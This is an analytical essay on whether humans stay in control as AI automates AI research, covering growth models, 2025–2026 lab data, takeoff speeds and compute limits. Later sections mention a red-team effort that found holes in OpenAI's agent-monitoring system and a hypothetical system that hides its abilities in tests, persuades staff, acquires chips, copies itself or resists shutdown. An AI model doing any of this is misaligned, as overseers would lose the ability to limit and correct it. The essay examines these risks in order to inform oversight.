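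The table shows how output changes when one of the inputs changes again. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(H × M).

| Elasticity of substitution | Human 1, machine 100 | Human 1, machine unlimited | Human 2, machine 100 | Human 0, machine 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 14.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.3 | No limit | 32.6 | 25 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of people almost doubles output, and without people there is no output. At an elasticity of 2, doubling their number adds about 8%, and without people the laboratory still produces 25. Only in this last case does human work "drop out" in the sense that the passive-observer claim requires.

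The research project with a human step follows the same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of 10% and 90% instead of equal weights. Anyone who believes that AI research contains such a step is therefore making a claim about elasticity, even if they don't use the term.

### What makes people replaceable

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions research "taste", a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, as something AI systems might lack. If machines lack taste and nothing else can stand in for it, the elasticity is low. But taste would matter less if a laboratory had enough computing power to try a thousand mediocre ideas instead of choosing ten good ones. How replaceable people are may therefore depend on how much experiments cost.

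It also depends on how a laboratory organises its work. When human review takes up 10 days of a 10.9-day project, a manager has a reason to review only a sample of the results, or to redesign the project so that it needs less review. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the economy in general in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect that many cognitive tasks may still need people and will then become bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. The people who do these tasks may therefore be important only for a while.

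Evidence on the elasticity itself is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing power to estimate how easily each replaces the other in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, think it is hard to determine how people, AI and experiments combine to produce better algorithms, because this depends on how much extra intelligence is worth in research and how people and AI systems differ, both of which they consider poorly understood.

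They also distinguish "automatability" from automation. They define AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Laboratories might still employ people after that, because new methods spread slowly or because the law requires it, so a finding that AI research is automatable would be much weaker than a finding that it has been automated.

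### When automated research accelerates

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and his co-authors (2026) studied the case in which AI does research as well as people do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the core of their model. It is Charles Jones's growth equation with AI labour (computing power times efficiency, C · A) in place of human researchers. With λ again standing for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find, this gives:

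dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 because β is positive, so growth is slower than exponential. Automation adds λ to the exponent, because every gain in efficiency also adds to the research workforce. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate gradually falls, even though machines still do all the research.

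In this model, an explosion can happen only without a fixed human workforce, but replacing people is not enough to cause one. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues quote that sentence as an example of the mistake of treating automation as sufficient, since diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent an explosion.

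Their own models let people and AI do research together. They use elasticity in its more general sense, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. In the simplest version with AI, two feedback loops matter. In one, existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if:

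E₁ + E₂ · E₃ > 1

E₁ is the response of new improvements to the existing level of algorithms, E₂ is their response to AI capability, and E₃ is the response of AI capability to better algorithms. The total response is E₁ + E₂ × E₃. If E₁ is 0.4, E₂ is 0.8 and E₃ is 1, the total is 1.2 and progress speeds up. If a shortage of human judgement lowers E₂ to 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that E₁ alone is well below 1.

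The inequality describes what happens when the number of human researchers stays constant, whether or not that number is zero. A laboratory could meet the condition with all its researchers still working and some of them irreplaceable, as long as it didn't need to keep hiring more. Acceleration that "sustains itself" in this sense therefore isn't evidence that people have become passive.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came out. They say this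 figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

Both numbers are uncertain. One term in the calculation, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the lower estimate gives a return of 1 and the higher one a return of about 2.1. The condition multiplies this return by two other terms, so doubling the return halves the product those two terms must reach. The calculation also needs the share of laboratories' research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers, and laboratories have published nothing on this.

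*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives another reason for caution. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its growth, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts". If training a model needs two processes that each use half the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

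Acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work, for example because data for that work is scarce. People might then lose their role in AI research but still be needed in nearly every other field.

Davidson and his co-authors' wider framework also includes feedback through revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable still. Separate loops can together pass the threshold even when none would pass it alone. As Cunningham and colleagues present the condition, contributions of 0.5 from research, 0.3 from buying training chips and data, and 0.3 from buying chips to run experiments and AI researchers would be enough, since they total 1.1.

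This version includes people as customers, managers and investors, but they don't make choices. The condition assumes that spending on chips and data rises in step with output. If investors became fearful or a government taxed the revenue, the loop would weaken, so the acceleration depends partly on the assumption that people keep reinvesting.

### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad doubts that growth would accelerate for long enough, whoever does the research. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the further claim that their intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this claim extraordinary, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

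Much of Thorstad's case rests on ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He accepts that machines may have advantages over human researchers, such as better memory, but says the easy discoveries run out for anyone. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement.

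He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits are likely to get in the way. When he wrote, the transistors in the best circuits were already only about ten atoms wide. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

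This last argument depends on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined by the odds of winning. A player whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially on the more basic measure. Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and this is one. It doesn't show that intelligence grows exponentially, because nobody has established which scale is the natural one, but linear ratings are only weak evidence against exponential growth.

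His argument about ideas is harder to answer in general terms, and the defenders mostly don't try. As he notes, many of their models already include diminishing returns. In the model with λ and β, the dispute is over whether the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The fishing analogy gives a reason to expect a positive β but doesn't show whether β is larger than λ.

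In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics, concluding that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do in a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

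I think the weaker version is the one to worry about here as well, because people can be left behind without anything approaching infinity.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case in which AI makes research ten times faster but the growth curve otherwise keeps its shape, so the world would get a decade of progress every year. The research project in which people still do 10% of the work comes close to this. It runs at 9 times the old speed, so a decade of progress takes about 13 months, even though people remain indispensable throughout. Thorstad's objections to sustained acceleration do not rule out the tenfold speedup.

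Thorstad's objections also do little to show that people would keep a part in the research. If ideas get harder to find, they get harder for machines to find too, and machines might still do all the research, only more slowly. Citing Bostrom, Thorstad notes that slower growth would give humanity more time to learn about superintelligence and react to it as it emerges.

### Who controls the scarce input

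Only a bottleneck in human work, or in something that people control, implies that people will still matter. Critics of the singularity often draw that conclusion from the existence of a bottleneck alone. Cunningham and colleagues discuss five possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Of these, only a shortage of human labour gives people a part in the research itself.

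Shortages of computing power could still slow AI research a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. In an automated laboratory with a million AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Two such laboratories could have equally long queues but differ in who decides which experiments get the chips. In one, a committee of people decides. In the other, an AI system decides, and no employee looks at the list. Research moves at the same speed in both. The committee can refuse a dangerous experiment or favour work on safety, while the staff of the second laboratory can only wait for results. They might still be able to cut off the electricity, but that power comes from controlling the supply, and they would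 have it even if there were no queue.

The people who control a scarce input may also be few. A chip manufacturer that refuses to sell, or a company head who decides how to use a data centre, can affect the course of AI research without contributing ideas to it. Most other people would have no such influence except through a government.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a case in which delay is easy to distinguish from control. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the reaction had reached the same average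 of 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The late neutrons only gave Fermi time. He could stop the reaction because he had rods that absorbed neutrons and understood the process well enough to know when to use them. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the story as an argument by analogy, and he notes that an AI system might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't push the rod back out.

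He uses the same number, the return on each round of investment, to describe three views of self-improving AI. If the return is well below 1, improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. For some time, the rest of the world contributes more than any one AI system, so people keep a share of the work and have "some chance to react". If the return is far above 1 and the gains come quickly, a single system could get far ahead of everyone else before it needed a new chip factory.

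People can also create a bottleneck by requiring a licence or a committee's approval for each new system. Cunningham and colleagues write that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even after the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

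## How much of AI research people still did in 2025 and 2026

People still took part in AI research at laboratories in 2025 and 2026, although growth models can leave them out. AI systems came to write most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the company's models improved about twice as fast as before. People still chose the problems and supervised the work. Most of the figures are self-reported by Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The main exception is a November 2026 outside review of Anthropic's internal data.

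### Who writes the code

*When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the same figure, but a headline in The Decoder put it above 90%.

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into two broad categories and puts writing code under engineering, so the figure covers only part of what researchers do. It also weights work by length rather than importance, so a thousand lines of routine tests count for more than a three-line change that keeps a training run from failing.

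Somebody also has to decide which code to accept. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of code that recent AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. The code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it. A maintainer who rejects that much code has a large effect on the software without writing any of it. At Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck by June, according to The Next Web.

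Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what this implies for research as a whole. He grants that eight times the code isn't eight times the research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he argues, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an individual researcher at Anthropic. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

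A simpler calculation than Kwa's shows how much the gain in research depends on the weight given to code. It assumes that code and all other inputs combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that the other inputs stay fixed. Eight times the code then produces about 2.8 times (√8) the research if code has half the weight, but about 1.7 times if it has a quarter.

### Who leads the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as code. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude carried the work forward under human supervision, a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4. People would therefore still have a supervising role even at a score of 100%, though the score wouldn't measure how seriously they took it.

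Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings were inflated equally in both months, the rise would still be real, but an outsider can't tell whether they were.

The AI commentator Benjamin Todd extended the trend and forecast that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The forecast assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. This is generous, because a company would normally hand over the easiest work first, although the models are also getting better.

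Part of the research work left to people is judgement about what to try. Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the step a person had chosen. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is evidence against the view that only people have research taste. But somebody had already picked the problem and started work on it, so the comparison doesn't cover the larger choice of what to study.

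OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. Among the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully, more than half still needed a person to intervene. Success in those cases belonged to a person and an agent together, and a count of completed tasks would hide that. OpenAI's target for a more independent AI researcher is March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress" towards one, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

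Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, this is one of the few tests in which people outside the AI companies judged the quality of the research.

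Agents do far better when the criteria for success are already defined. One benchmark tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's essay, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. In April 2026, METR described agents completing coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding an existing program of 16,000 lines. In both cases the agents had a finished piece of work to match, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had only a question.

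METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. These measurements have become less useful as models have improved. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that the result depended heavily on how it chose to handle the runs. On 20 November METR wrote that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. Its analysis also covered the limits of the models' judgement. A time horizon describes what a model can do alone, but a laboratory may use the model for much less than that or check everything it does.

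### How much faster the staff think they work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought a gain of that size very unlikely. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up for technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing.

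Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 researchers in a smaller survey at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. He concluded that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain how good Mythos was.

By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting in informal Slack polls that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

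Such answers run high partly because AI changes which tasks people do. An engineer might have an agent build a set of charts in ten minutes that would have taken her a day. But if the charts weren't worth a day of her time, she would never have made them herself, and their value to the project may be small. A survey of technical workers by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. The 349 respondents put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that.

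Experiments avoid the problem of self-report but have struggled to keep up with AI tools and their adoption. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. The tools have changed too much since then for that result to apply to 2026. METR started a second study, but so many developers had adopted AI by then that its sample was no longer reliable, and it had to redesign the experiment. Developers who won't work without AI, for instance, may not join a trial that could require them to.

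### How fast the models improve

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, records of autonomous research contributions, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

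METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering its other evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

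METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the causes simply add up, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, rather than 1.9 times.

This was more than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimates had also been lower. In September, it reported no sustained doubling of pace in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz puts the estimate at that time at at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave an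 estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic's estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 both fall within METR's confidence interval. Because that interval extends below 2, the benchmark data don't establish that the pace has doubled, but they do make it hard to argue that nothing has changed.

In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. That need not conflict with METR's findings, which concern a different company and a different kind of task. METR warns that Anthropic's index may exaggerate improvement because it concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Models could be getting much better at these tasks while making little progress on messier research. METR also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually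 slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison. But its estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR's researchers saw the redacted evidence, except for a few items that Anthropic withheld even from them. They still disagreed considerably, although most people on the project came to believe in a rough doubling, according to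 the German version of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

METR's findings on how AI speeds up research matter more for the passive-observer claim than the size of the speedup. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people and contributing less through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon become more important. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So in October 2026 Anthropic was making about two years of progress in one year but still needed its researchers to do it.

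If the twelvefold gains in the Slack polls were real, it would be odd for the company's pace only to double. Either the employees were overestimating their gains or something else, such as the computing power for experiments, was limiting the company's overall progress. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation extends a trend that people and AI produced together to a stage at which AI would have to work without people.

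### What the human share leaves out

In its June essay, Anthropic sketched three futures for AI research. In the one it thinks it is heading for, people keep control of the direction, and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If the people's own output stayed the same, they would do between 1% and 0.1% of the work while still making every decision about what the work is for. Measuring their share alone could not distinguish this future from another of the three, in which AI systems build their own successors and computing power sets the pace.

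The table shows which of the five human roles each measurement bears on.

| Measurement | Figure | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic written by Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 | Doing the research, but only the coding |
| Research at Anthropic that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Doing the research; the definition assumes that people supervise |
| Next steps on which Anthropic's model beat a person | 64%, April 2026 | Doing the research, including small choices of direction |
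| OpenAI agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed intervention | Over half, September 2026 | Doing and checking the research |
| Agents' answers to unpublished research questions that the authors accepted | None of two, July 2026 | Checking results |
| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff | About 12 times, October 2026 | None directly; it concerns speed |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times, October 2026 | None directly; it concerns speed |

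None of these figures measures who chooses the goals of the research or whether anyone could stop it. Public information about who chooses the goals comes mainly from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, says that people still set its priorities. That may well be true, but a manager who approves every list of projects an AI system draws up could say the same. It would help to know how often people reject the system's proposals and whether the research changes when they do.

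People may do a smaller share of the research at one company than at another and still have more control over it. For example, staff at a company where agents do 90% of the research may understand the results and be able to halt any project, while a company that uses agents for 10% of its research may have nobody who reads what the agents produce.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* treats how much automation speeds up a developer's progress separately from whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. The second question needs a different kind of test. In the autumn of 2026, for example, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and they found a number of new vulnerabilities. Agents could exploit such vulnerabilities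 whether they did a tenth of the company's research or nearly all of it, though they would have many more opportunities in the second case.

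## Whether people can follow and stop a process faster than themselves

In October 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, a pace that still leaves people time to discuss what is happening. The claim that humans will be passive observers depends on a later stage, when events move faster than people can react and people no longer understand them. Writers often treat these two assumptions as one. But extra time helps people who are only too slow to react, and it may not help at all if they can't understand what they are seeing.

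### How long a takeoff lasts

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his durations as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades to centuries for a slow one. In a slow takeoff, people have time to adapt and respond. A reader's summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom as writing that in a fast one, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". People's fate then depends on the preparations they have already made.

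Other writers attach different durations to the same words. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards. Under "Plan A", the United States and China would agree to slow AI development. Introducing a 2026 podcast interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that the period would still feel faster than any other in human history, and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

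Whether a takeoff is too fast also depends on who has to react. A laboratory manager can stop a training run within minutes of deciding to, while a legislature may need a year to pass a law. A three-month takeoff would therefore leave enough time for the manager to act but not the legislature. Bostrom's inference is most convincing for a takeoff of minutes or hours, which could happen while the manager is asleep. People outside the laboratories may also start reacting late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a case in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy, so people elsewhere see little of it until a company releases something.

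Some authors make human helplessness part of the definition of a hard takeoff. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes a hard takeoff as one with "no opportunity for human intervention", and infers that everything depends on the design of the first system. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued from the same dependence that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if the first systems have the right values and keep them, because more capable systems would carry out the changes more precisely and thoughtfully. His argument implies that speed is mainly a problem when people may have to correct something.

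Critics doubt that a takeoff could be so short. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea of going from subhuman to superhuman AI in days or hours absurd, because scientific and engineering projects don't work on that timescale. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff partly because a human-level system could quickly read the whole internet. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book, a commenter asked why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers now train language models on much of the internet long before the models match people at everything, which supports the commenter's point.

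*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence helps because nobody knows which hypotheses are true, but that for the same reason even a very intelligent system has to test its hypotheses, and tests in the physical world take time. The paper rates how well an agent can predict test results with a number, β, which is 1 for perfect prediction. A better predictor's speed advantage over a worse one can't exceed the ratio of their βs, so if human researchers score 0.1, even a perfect predictor is at most ten times as fast. The paper makes an exception for digital work with quick tests and no chokepoints, although the ratio still applies there.

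AI research is the field closest to that exception, but it still has to wait for training runs on a limited supply of chips, which makes a takeoff within minutes hard to believe. A takeoff over months is much more plausible and would still be too fast for most governments to respond to.

### Where the event-horizon comparison fails

Vinge's school takes its name from the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole. No signal from inside that boundary can reach an outside observer. *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a Pacific Standard review of Bostrom's book, makes the school's point about prediction when it calls a future that overhauls people's basic notions of reality and consciousness "by definition, unknowable to us".

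Being unable to predict a process doesn't entail being unable to stop it. A croupier can't predict where the ball will land but can stop the wheel. Nor does prediction guarantee control, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second and can do nothing about it. An argument that people can't predict the singularity therefore doesn't show that they can't stop it, although the comparison with a black hole easily suggests this too, because nothing that falls into a black hole can get out.

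A defender could answer that someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, if stopping an AI system is a contest with that system, people may lose because they can't foresee what it will do. This is a better argument, but it also assumes that the system, unlike the ball on the roulette wheel, resists being stopped and can interfere with whatever people would use to stop it.

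Even when a process doesn't resist being stopped, it can do harm if people understand it too poorly to know when to stop it. Fermi's team knew which measurements to watch. When people don't understand a process that well, they can agree beforehand on a limit that applies once a measurement reaches a set value, whatever is happening inside the process.

### A limit on growth

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Let capability I start at 1 and grow according to:

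dI/dt = I²

The solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and becomes infinite at t = 1.

Now suppose that people control the computing power and release it so that growth can't exceed 4 per unit of time. Since growth equals I², the limit has no effect until I reaches 2, at t = 0.5. From then on capability rises in a straight line:

I = 2 + 4(t − 0.5)

With the limit, I is 4 at t = 1, when it would otherwise have become infinite, and it reaches 100 at t = 25 instead of t = 0.99. If one unit of time is a year, the limit gives people 24 more years, without anyone having to predict what a system with a capability of 100 would do.

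The operators did have to keep cutting the supply of computing power. Let C be the available computing power as a share of the original amount, and let growth be C · I². To hold growth at 4, the operators have to cut C to 4/I², which is a quarter of the original at t = 1 and a sixteenth at t = 2. Freezing the number of chips would leave the original explosion unchanged, because better software drives it in this example. The operators would have to keep taking chips away from an increasingly useful system, and to know how many to take, they would need an honest measurement of its capability.

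People would also have to start applying the limit on time. At t = 0.9, unlimited growth is 100 per unit, 25 times the limit. If the units are years, that is less than five months after the limit should have taken effect. Bostrom is therefore right that much depends on earlier preparation. But people would apply the limit during the takeoff, and could tighten or abandon it as they learned more.

A committee that votes on each new generation once a month would also keep growth finite, but it is a weaker check. With the same squared feedback, each generation adds the square of its predecessor's capability, so capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The committee keeps its veto throughout, but at its fifth meeting it votes on a system about 1,800 times as capable as the one it approved a month earlier, and its experience with that earlier system may be little help. *The Dynamics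 of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a general danger of self-improvement, because bigger jumps between releases remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

### Who would enforce it

A capable system that wanted more computing power might understate its abilities in tests, persuade an employee to help it, or find chips elsewhere. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the word "correction" for people noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. Correction is easy when a laboratory sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The paper concludes that human efforts might well be enough, but aren't guaranteed to be.

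Operators can enforce a limit more easily if they impose it early. With an early limit, the operators in the example face a system with a capability of 4 at t = 1, and it still depends on machines in buildings they control. If they wait until t = 0.99 to impose the limit, they face a system with a capability of 100. Vinge's argument that a fast mind would talk its way out of confinement applies much more strongly to the second system.

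A rival developer that started with half the capability and ignored the limit would have capability 1/(2 − t) and would overtake the limited developer at about t = 1.87. Limiting one developer therefore provides safety only until an unlimited one catches up. The limit has to cover both, and someone has to be able to count their chips.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, mention recent proposals that include caps on computing power for capabilities research and a compulsory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research. They also think a secret project inside a laboratory would be hard to hide, because frontier research needs large amounts of computing power and laboratories track who uses it. This argument applies to projects hidden from a company's own management, but not to cases where the management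 wants to break the rules.

### What happens to human review when output doubles

Ordinary software companies already have a small version of this problem, since AI helps programmers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

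Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company coped mainly by handing review to machines:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
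| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

People's attention stayed about the same as the amount of work grew. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The evidence on quality is more reassuring. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes, perhaps because much of the lost human review had never caught many problems. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and maintenance problems, and that the company, which put no cap on spending on AI tools, was an unusually favourable case.

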